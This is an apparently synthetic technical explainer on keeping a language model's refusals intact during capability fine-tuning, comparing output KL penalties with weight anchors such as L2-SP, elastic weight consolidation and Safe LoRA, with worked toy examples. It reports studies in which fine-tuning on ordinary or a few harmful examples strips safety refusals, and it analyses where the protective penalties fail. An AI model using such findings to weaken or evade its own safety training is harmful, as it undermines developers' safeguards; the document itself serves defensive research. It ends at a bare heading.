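# Anchoring a language model to its safety-trained weights instead of its outputs

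## Why anchor a model to its safety-trained weights

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes an answer by sampling one token at a time. Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining fits them to trillions of tokens of text and produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Safety training teaches the model to refuse them, using examples of good answers and feedback on the model's own answers. Capability training on mathematics, code or a customer's data often follows, and it changes the same weights.

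Fine-tuning a model after safety training can weaken its refusals even when none of the new data is harmful. The usual protection penalises changes in the model's outputs. A weight anchor is instead any penalty or projection that limits how, or how far, the parameters move from the aligned weights $\theta^*$, their values at the end of safety training.

The sequence is easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps that turn the base model into a reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate about 2.27 million written answers, of which some 90,000, or 4 per cent, come from safety datasets. Direct preference optimisation then trains it to favour the better answer in each of 200,000 pairs, about 12,000 of which use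 prompts from the same safety datasets. Reinforcement learning comes last, on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The first two steps mix safety and capability data, so safety training is not cleanly separate from capability training. The natural place to divide them is just before reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose at each step, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7, so capability training does not have to reduce safety.

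### How harmless data erodes refusals

Further training sometimes makes a model much less safe, though. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and trained them further on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They made a single pass through each dataset and, for Llama, used the officially recommended settings. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after the training, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored every response for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

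| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), which the researchers kept the same for both measurements. In both models, the damage was greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

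Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the erosion. The model may forget its safety training as new data overwrites it, or the new data may push it towards helpfulness and so against caution. In a side experiment directly relevant to weight anchors, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the erosion worse, and the researchers suspect this is because they made updates to the weights larger and less stable. More passes through the data did not reliably increase the harm, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful questions. The distance the weights move may therefore explain some of the erosion, but not all of it.

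Both models date from 2023 and were fine-tuned to imitate written answers, so the numbers do not carry over to a current model trained with reinforcement learning. They do show that a model can lose its refusals without anyone intending it. An attacker can also remove them deliberately. In the same work, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Anchoring helps a developer who wants to keep the refusals, but an attacker who controls the training run will leave the anchor out.

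### Which prompts the usual protection covers

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and training on the reward alone may teach the first model to exploit them. For that reason, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the objective usually carries a penalty:

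$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer that the current model $\pi_\theta$ writes, and $r$ is the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the RL; in the case at issue here it is the safety-trained model, considered through its outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

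$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Implementations often estimate the KL divergence from the reference model token by token. Suppose the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.01 and training has raised that to 0.5. Each time the current model writes the token, the penalty subtracts $\beta \ln 50$, or about $3.9\beta$, from the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\beta$ as setting a trade-off: the model may improve its reward, but it is penalized for making likely what the reference model gave low probability.

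The $x \sim \mathcal{D}$ in this output KL penalty matters for safety because it means the penalty is averaged only over training prompts. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains no requests for help with a poison, the model's answers to such requests can drift arbitrarily far without increasing the penalty.

Reasoning RL, or RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code, so $\mathcal{D}$ seldom contains harmful requests. For example, *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a dataset of 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which give the model no reason to refuse. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The recipe subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's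 reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes the tokens of that attempt more likely, and a negative result makes them less likely. The recipe filters out problems that all 16 attempts solve, or all fail, because they provide no training signal. This training raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from near zero to 50 per cent.

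A penalty on the training prompts could also preserve behaviour on other prompts, since the same weights serve them all, but the early evidence is discouraging. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that RL on customer prompts lowered performance on several public language benchmarks. Raising the KL coefficient reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored scores on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better, and at one setting it reversed the losses on both tests with little loss of reward. The experiment is old by the field's standards and measured reading comprehension rather than refusal, but it resembles the case in question because the RL prompts did not keep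 the tested skill in use.

That result also suggests putting the missing prompts back, which helps. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 per cent to 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 per cent, still well above the original 5.5. With RL the gain can be much larger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on just under 4,000 safety-related prompts (about half of them harmless) and 3,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for safe answers. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, fell from 50.2 per cent to zero on plainly worded requests. It fell only from 100 to 96 per cent on HCoT, an attack that manipulates the model's reasoning.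 The model had little safety training to begin with, so the experiment tested building refusals rather than keeping them. Still, the HCoT result points to the difficulty with any remedy that works through prompts, which is that somebody has to think of the prompts first.

### What the penalty costs, and who leaves it out

Even on the prompts it covers, the penalty limits how much the model learns. *CARE-RFT* (2026) attributes this to the logarithm in the penalty's formula. As the reference model's probability for a token approaches zero, the penalty for using that token grows without limit and outweighs the reward. This discourages new lines of reasoning, which would have to begin with such improbable tokens. In the paper's experiments, RL without the penalty brought larger gains on the MATH benchmark than RL with it, but the models trained with the penalty kept their calibration (the match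 between confidence and accuracy) and their factual reliability.

Raising $\beta$ does not make the penalty more selective. At 1.0, which *ARMOR* (2026) uses as a stress test, it penalizes all deviations equally, whether or not they are useful. The reference there is the best model so far in the run instead of the initial one, a choice some recipes make to let learning continue. But once the reference moves with training, staying close to it no longer means staying close to the safety-trained model.

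A model trained with a KL term may still learn new behaviour. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) cites ProRL, a method of prolonged training with explicit KL control and periodic resets. ProRL's developers report that it reaches solutions that sampling from the starting model does not.

Many developers have nevertheless stopped using the KL term. *DAPO* removes it on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is "not necessary". This is reasonable if the concern is mathematics scores. Checkable answers also leave less room for the errors of a learned reward, which were the main reason for the penalty. But the argument does not address safety, and DAPO started from a base model, which had little safety training to protect. Developers have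 since dropped the term when training models that do have safety training. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in omitting it. Ettinger and colleagues also omit it for Olmo 3 and describe this as common practice, though their RL starts from a model that has just learned to refuse. In 2026, *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* runs all its RL stages on a DAPO objective without a KL term, and Zhang and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in both places where their software allows one, the reward and the loss. Zhang and colleagues are training for safety, but they reward safe answers directly. The practice is not universal, and Tu and colleagues describe a KL penalty to the base model as typical of RLVR.

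With $\beta$ at zero, no term in the objective refers to the safety-trained model. The one restraint left in these recipes is clipping, which limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move from the safety-trained model. In DAPO, a token gains nothing further from training within a round once its probability exceeds 1.28 times what it was when the model wrote the current batch of answers. The next round starts from wherever this one ended, so a token with probability 0.01 could pass 0.8 after eighteen rounds of such increases.

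### Restraining the weights instead

A good deal of fine-tuning, and one family of weight anchors, relies on LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ of a layer frozen and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank $r = 16$, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Zhang and colleagues use rank 16 and $\alpha = 32$ in the supervised part of their training, then merge the correction into the original weights. The low rank restricts the shape of the change but not its size, so LoRA by itself does not guarantee that refusals are preserved. LoRA does conveniently keep the whole change to a layer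 in one separate matrix, which a developer can inspect or alter before merging.

Weight anchors come in three families. A proximal L2 penalty is proportional to $\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$, the squared distance from the aligned weights, and treats all parameters equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) scales each parameter's contribution to that penalty by the parameter's estimated Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter alters the output probabilities on chosen prompts. Projection methods such as Safe LoRA edit the update itself. In selected layers, they keep only the part of the update that lies along directions computed from the difference between the aligned and the base model's weights. In 2023, Qi and colleagues named regularised fine-tuning and continual learning, the field EWC comes from, as possible remedies but did not test them.

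All three methods are attractive because they restrain the weights regardless of the prompt. If the parameters stayed exactly at $\theta^*$, the model would answer every request as it did before, including requests that no one thought to put in a training set. If they stay close, its answers should stay close too, but how close depends on which parameters moved and in what direction, and some must move for the model to reason better. EWC and Safe LoRA also rely on prompts or a second model to decide which movements matter. It is an empirical question whether restraining the weights can protect behaviour that the training prompts never exercise and still let the model learn to reason better.

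## What distance in weights and distance in outputs each measure

A developer can measure how far training has moved a model by comparing its parameters or by comparing its outputs. For the parameters, write $\Delta\theta = \theta - \theta^*$ for the change from the aligned weights. The squared L2 distance is the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 = \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

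No prompt appears in this formula. To compare outputs, on the other hand, the developer has to choose some prompts. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, define the distance between two networks as the average discrepancy between their outputs over a distribution of inputs. They leave the measure of discrepancy open. With KL divergence and a prompt distribution $P$, the distance from the reference model is

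$$D_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The output KL penalty is $\beta$ times this quantity, with the training prompts as $P$.

The value of the KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. KL(new‖reference), the form above, averages over the new model's answers, which an RL run already has. KL(reference‖new) averages over the reference model's answers. The two values are nearly equal when the change between the models is small.

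### A model with two parameters

A model with two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, shows how distance in weights and distance in outputs can differ. Each prompt is a pair of numbers, $x$. The model gives the desired answer with probability $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The desired answer is the correct solution on the maths prompt, $x = (1,0)$, and a refusal on the harmful prompt, $x = (0,1)$. The aligned weights are $(0,4)$, so the model solves the maths problem with probability $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and refuses the harmful request with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$.

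Now consider two updates. Update A adds $(4,0)$ to the weights, and update B adds $(0,-4)$.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 distance | 16 | 16 |
| Probability of solving the maths problem | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Probability of refusing the harmful request | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.50 |
| KL(new‖reference) on the maths prompt | 0.60 | 0 |
| KL(new‖reference) on the harmful prompt | 0 | 1.33 |

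The figure of 0.60 comes from the definition of KL, summed over the two possible answers: $0.982\ln(0.982/0.5) + 0.018\ln(0.018/0.5)$.

Update A is what the developer wants, and update B halves the refusals for no gain. L2 distance cannot distinguish them. KL on the maths prompt penalises A and is exactly zero for B, so raising $\beta$ would only increase the penalty on A. KL on the harmful prompt ranks the two correctly, but a run that trains only on mathematics never computes it.

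An advantage of L2 distance is that keeping it small can limit how much the outputs change on every prompt at once. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if the outputs change by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move, whatever the input, then models with close weights have close outputs under any distribution of inputs. In the two-parameter model, the slope of $\sigma$ is at most ¼, so a move of length 0.2 can change the probability on either prompt by at most 0.05. Updates A and B have length 4, so their bound is 1, which is uninformative because a probability can never change by more than 1. For a deep network, nobody knows a useful value of $L$, and the bound is probably informative only for moves too small to teach the model much.

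### From KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

One fix is to compute the KL divergence on safety prompts, which requires running those prompts through the model throughout capability training. A second-order expansion approximates this divergence and requires running the prompts only once, before capability training starts.

*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) sets out the derivation in general form. Take one prompt $x$ and put the reference model first:

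$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi_{\theta^*+\Delta\theta}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta^*}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta^*+\Delta\theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at the aligned weights, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the answer's log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives. For small $\Delta\theta$,

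$$\log \pi_{\theta^*+\Delta\theta}(y\mid x) \approx \log \pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x) + \Delta\theta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

Substituting this into the KL removes the first term, because it cancels. The second term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \sum_y \pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

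This makes sense, because KL is never negative and equals zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there must be zero. Only the term in $H$ remains. The fact that probabilities always sum to 1 also gives $-\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, and this matrix is the Fisher information:

$$F_x = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g\,g^\top\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F_x\,\Delta\theta$$

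The diagonal entries of $F_x$ measure how strongly each parameter affects the answer probabilities, and the off-diagonal entries show whether the effects of two parameters reinforce or offset each other. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives the same expansion for KL(new‖reference), so swapping the two models doesn't change the KL divergence up to second order.

Averaging over prompts gives $F_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[F_x]$, and $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F_P\,\Delta\theta$ approximates the KL divergence on those prompts only. A developer who wants to protect refusals therefore averages over safety prompts. Training then needs only $F_P$ and $\theta^*$ to compute the penalty, so it doesn't have to replay the prompts. But the penalty protects other kinds of requests only to the extent that they depend on the same directions in the weights. *Elastic weight consolidation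 for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) notes that replacing $F_P$ with the identity matrix recovers L2 distance. That distance does not depend on the prompts.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the expansion to safety. They define the loss of an alignment skill, such as refusal, as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers to prompts that test it. If the aligned model already gives each answer its ideal probability, this loss equals KL(reference‖new) on those prompts, and the Fisher formula follows. No real model meets that condition exactly, but the paper shows that its main theorems need only a weaker condition that holds near $\theta^*$.

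The matrix $F_P$ is hard to store because it has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues therefore work on one weight matrix at a time and compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers by a random projection. They estimate $F$ from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and then compute the score $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ for models they fine-tuned on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning of two small models, the score was clearly higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected for their damaging effect. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. The formula is therefore somewhat informative about real models, but not reliable.

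### Confident refusals count for little

In the two-parameter model the Fisher matrix has a simple form. The gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)x$ for the desired answer and $-px$ for the other, where $p = \sigma(w\cdot x)$. Weighting the two outer products by $p$ and $1-p$ gives

$$F_x = p(1-p)\,xx^\top$$

At the aligned weights, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the maths prompt and only 0.0177 on the harmful one. The estimated KL divergence for update B on the harmful prompt is $\tfrac12 \times 0.0177 \times 16 \approx 0.14$, but the true KL(new‖reference) is 1.33, more than nine times as large. KL(reference‖new) is 0.60, also well above the estimate.

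This is because $\sigma$ is nearly flat where the model is almost certain. Around $w_2 = 4$, a small change in the weight barely changes the refusal probability, so the Fisher information is small. The curve is steeper further down, but a Fisher matrix computed at $\theta^*$ does not reflect that.

On the maths prompt, the estimate is too high instead of too low. The model starts undecided, where $\sigma$ is steepest, so the estimate for A is 2.0 when the true value is 0.60. If a developer averages the Fisher matrix over both prompts, the penalty is 1.0 on A and 0.07 on B, even though B is the worse update, with a true average of 0.66 against 0.30 for A. So it matters a good deal that the matrix is computed from safety prompts alone.

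A larger penalty coefficient would fix the problem only if every estimate were too low by the same factor, but the factor varies between prompts. A harmful request that the model refuses with probability 0.6 has a sensitivity $p(1-p)$ of 0.24, about twelve times that of a request it refuses with probability 0.98. The penalty therefore gives the weakest protection to the refusals that the aligned model had learned best. This weighting makes some sense for small changes to the weights, which overturn hesitant refusals more easily, but it is wrong when training moves the weights far enough to overturn confident refusals as well.

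A common shortcut makes the estimate less accurate. The Fisher matrix is an expectation over answers the model itself would give, but many implementations use only the answer recorded in the dataset, which produces what is called the empirical Fisher. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) compares the two definitions and shows that the empirical version weights each example by the squared size of its loss gradient. In the two-parameter model, with a refusal as the recorded answer, the sensitivity falls from $p(1-p)$ to $(1-p)^2$, or from 0.0177 to 0.0003. The estimated KL of update B drops to 0.0026, about 1/500 of the true value.

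In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) trace the same effect through the last layer of an image classifier. When the classifier assigns the right class a probability near 1, the gradients almost vanish for every class, so the weights that produce the correct answer look unimportant. This happens often, because developers normally compute the matrix at the end of training, on examples the model has just learned. The resulting loss of accuracy seems modest on at least one benchmark. When Wiest removed the gradient-size weighting from EWC, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points on ImageNet-R, a set of image-classification tasks. That result concerns classification accuracy and is not an estimate for refusals.

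### When prompts share weights

The example is unrealistic in that each prompt uses a single weight. Training on the maths prompt would never produce update B, because the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is zero. Real networks use the same weights for many kinds of prompt, which is how harmless training can damage refusals.

If the harmful prompt is $(-0.5, 1)$ instead of $(0,1)$, the aligned model still refuses with probability 0.98, but update A, which improves mathematics, now reduces that probability to 0.88. A different update, $(4,2)$, brings the same gain in mathematics and leaves refusal at 0.98, because the increase in $w_2$ exactly offsets the effect of $w_1$. Its squared L2 distance is 20, compared with 16 for A, so an L2 penalty favours A even though A weakens refusals. The full Fisher matrix from the harmful prompt ranks the two updates correctly, with a penalty of zero for $(4,2)$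 and 0.035 for A.

This correct ranking depends on the off-diagonal entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal to save memory, and the estimate for $(4,2)$ then becomes 0.071, twice that of A. The diagonal entries show that both weights matter to the refusal but not that their changes cancel.

Because of this sharing, a KL penalty on the training prompts also limits some changes to refusals, but it doesn't limit weight changes that have little or no effect on the model's outputs for those prompts.

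### The same function in different weights

L2 distance also depends on how one writes the network down, as LoRA's product $BA$ shows. Multiplying every entry of $B$ by 10 and dividing every entry of $A$ by 10 changes the sizes of the factors but leaves the product, and therefore all the model's answers, unchanged. For example, if $b$ and $a$ are single numbers whose product is 4, the pair $(2,2)$ has a sum of squares of 8, while the pair $(20,0.2)$ has a sum of about 400.

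The choice of factors also affects training. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that the gradient for each factor is the gradient for the product multiplied by the other factor, so starting pairs with the same product get different updates under both ordinary gradient descent and Adam (the standard optimiser for language models). *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) proves that suitably rescaled learning rates can compensate for this, so that the product follows the same course. Two runs can therefore produce the same model at every step and still differ in the size of their factors. A developer who wants to penalise distance from the aligned weights should compute it on the merged change, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, which does not depend on how the two factors share the scale.

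The merged weights are not unique either. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged but can move its weights far. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) makes the general point that a network's input–output map does not determine the norm of the weights that encode it. In experiments for *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), networks from three random initialisations began far apart in weights and moved further apart, while their outputs started close together and followed a shared path until late in training.

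Most of this is harmless for an anchor, because training starts at $\theta^*$ and gradient descent is unlikely to swap neurons. Scale does matter. An equal penalty on all weights treats a change of 0.01 the same in every layer, but that change may alter the output far more in a layer with tiny weights than in one with large weights.

The Fisher formula corrects for scale. Suppose the two-parameter model stores $v = 10w_2$ instead of $w_2$. Update B then changes $v$ by −40, and its squared L2 distance rises from 16 to 1,600. The Fisher entry for $v$ is 100 times smaller than the one for $w_2$, so the Fisher estimate is still 0.14. According to *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018), this invariance in a sense singles out the Fisher matrix among possible measures. For a nonlinear change of variables, such as splitting a weight into two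 factors, the estimates before and after the change agree exactly only for very small updates.

### When the move is large

The expansion drops every term beyond the second order, and those terms grow faster than the ones it keeps. Carrying out update B in stages shows how quickly the error builds up on the original harmful prompt, $(0,1)$:

| Change in $w_2$ | Refusal probability | True KL(new‖reference) | Fisher estimate | True value ÷ estimate |
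|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.97 | 0.0018 | 0.0014 | 1.3 |
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 3.7 |
| −4 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.14 | 9.4 |

The estimate is tolerably accurate while refusals are still safe and poor by the time they are at risk. This is a drawback in a safety penalty, but the estimate still grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so a large enough coefficient can keep them in the range where the estimate is accurate. It is hard to tell from the formula alone how large the coefficient must be.

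In a large network, the directions that the Fisher matrix identifies as sensitive can also change as the weights move. Springer and colleagues argue that treating the matrix as fixed is valid only very close to $\theta^*$, because a direction that had no effect on refusals at the start can acquire one. Recomputing the matrix during training would track these changes, but once the model has drifted, the new matrix measures the drifted model's sensitivities rather than the safety-trained ones the penalty was meant to preserve.

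Experiments on smaller networks also indicate that the formula has a limited range. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tests a closely related formula, the second-order expansion of the loss on earlier tasks. The expansion was accurate within a ball around the old solution but not outside it, and it was generally more accurate at low learning rates, which keep updates small. Dhawan and colleagues trained a network on two simple curve-fitting tasks in turn. Both EWC and a version that linearises the network in its parameters, without EWC's diagonal approximation, failed to preserve the first curve. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the weak results of such penalties in general to the second-order approximation.

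Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On a benchmark in which a network learns 100 image classes in stages, EWC reached an average accuracy of 71.6 per cent. The linearised version reached 77.6 per cent, close to the 78.3 per cent of a method that avoids linearising in the parameters. If the second-order approximation were the main problem, the linearised version should have done badly too. But it also had stored examples from the earlier stages, which EWC did not, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of those examples from the harm from EWC's diagonal approximation.

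## Pulling all weights equally toward the aligned model

The proximal L2 penalty adds the squared distance from the aligned weights to whatever loss $L$ the capability training minimises:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2, \qquad \nabla \tilde L(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta) + \lambda\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent is then

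$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta) - \eta\lambda\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The last term closes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the gap between the current weights and $\theta^*$. If training has moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, the term pulls it back by 0.001. Ordinary weight decay, which is often used to limit overfitting, has the same form with zero in place of $\theta^*$. It would pull the same weight 0.006 toward zero and keep pulling it below 0.50, even if the new data gave no reason to change it.

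Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, so the pull stays equal across parameters only if the developer applies it separately, after the rescaling. When an aligned model is trained with LoRA, the frozen weights are $\theta^*$. Ordinary weight decay on the factors $A$ and $B$ shrinks the correction that LoRA adds to $\theta^*$, so it already acts as a weak anchor, drawing the merged model toward the aligned one.

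### The penalty's origin in image recognition

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed the penalty for image classifiers in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. They called it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", and wanted it to improve accuracy on a new task with few training images. A classifier pretrained on photographs of places and then fine-tuned on indoor scenes reached 84.2 per cent accuracy on the new task with L2-SP, against 79.6 per cent with ordinary weight decay. Its accuracy on the original task fell by 5.3 percentage points with L2-SP and by 24.1 with weight decay. For a classifier pretrained on general objects and fine-tuned on dog breeds, the corresponding drops were 4.7 and 14.1 points.

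These differences are large, but the comparison somewhat favors the method because the baseline's weight decay pulls the network away from its starting point. The gain on the new task also depends on how close that task is to the old one. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that L2-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets unlike the original training images.

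An appendix by Li and colleagues shows where the penalised training ends up, under the simplifying assumption that the new task's loss is quadratic. Let $\theta^{\text{new}}$ be the weights that minimise that loss without any penalty, and let $h_i$ be its curvature along direction $i$ (an eigenvector of its matrix of second derivatives). Along each such direction, the solution is a weighted average:

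$$\tilde\theta_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}\,\theta^{\text{new}}_i + \frac{\lambda}{h_i+\lambda}\,\theta^*_i$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model moves 90 per cent of the way to the new optimum along a direction of curvature 9, but only 9 per cent along a direction of curvature 0.1. The equal pull therefore suppresses changes that barely help the new task and allows most of the change in directions that help it most. This avoids needless damage, but $h_i$ depends only on the new task, so the penalty also allows most of the change in a direction that is very useful for mathematics but weakens refusals.

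### What each part of Lisa contributes

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, used a proximal penalty to preserve a language model's safety during fine-tuning. They considered a company that fine-tunes its model on data uploaded by customers, some of it harmful. They first trained Llama-2-7B on safe answers, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples, mostly from a sentiment-classification task, with 0 to 30 per cent harmful examples mixed in. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen malicious instructions that a moderation model flags as unsafe.

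Lisa alternates between two phases, by default 100 steps on safety data and then 900 steps on the customer's data. In each phase, the loss includes a proximal penalty on the distance from the weights at the end of the previous phase. The anchor therefore moves at every switch and is $\theta^*$ only at the start of the run.

Huang and colleagues added the penalty because alternation alone became less effective when they shortened the safety phase. With 10 per cent harmful data, the harmful score was 46.0 when the phases were equally long, 48.4 with the 100/900 split and 51.6 with no safety phase. The weights also swung further between phases when the safety phase was short, and the penalty limits that swing. The researchers then tested the two parts separately. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, the results were:

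| Fine-tuning method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3 | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1 | 95.2% |
| Penalty only | 32.5 | 87.0% |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.6 | 94.8% |

The penalty provides almost all of the safety, and alternating between phases mostly restores the accuracy lost to the penalty. Surprisingly, adding safety data to the penalty makes the model more harmful, probably because the anchor moves only when the phases switch. Huang and colleagues explain that without switching, the penalty holds the model near its starting point.

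The penalty-only run is thus the closest of the four to a strict weight anchor, and it kept the model about as safe as one that spent every step on safety data, whose harmful score was 33.8. But the anchor also stopped the model from learning anything measurable from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 4.2 per cent, against 4.3 for the model that never trained on GSM8K and 14.3 with the 100/900 split. A weaker penalty might have left room to learn, but the researchers varied the penalty's strength only in the full method. Raising it from 0.1 to 10 in that method lowered the harmful score from 47.4 to 36.3 and accuracy on sentiment classification from 96.3 to 94.5 per cent.

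### Smaller steps, interpolation and averaging

A developer can keep a model close to $\theta^*$ without adding a penalty to the loss. The simplest way is to lower the learning rate, which shortens every step. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Neither method uses $\theta^*$, so a long enough run can still end far from it.

Interpolation works after training has finished. The developer takes the fine-tuned weights $\theta$ and moves them part of the way back:

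$$\theta_s = \theta^* + s\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

This requires no retraining, so trying several values of $s$ and measuring safety and capability at each takes little compute. But it shrinks every change by the same factor, including the changes the new task needs most, which a penalty during training would have left mostly intact.

Averaging takes place during training. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second set of weights $\bar\theta$, starts it at $\theta^*$ and updates it after each step:

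$$\bar\theta_t = \mu\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,\theta_t$$

The average lags behind the current weights and smooths out their fluctuations, and a higher $\mu$ makes it lag more.

### How far ordinary tuning goes

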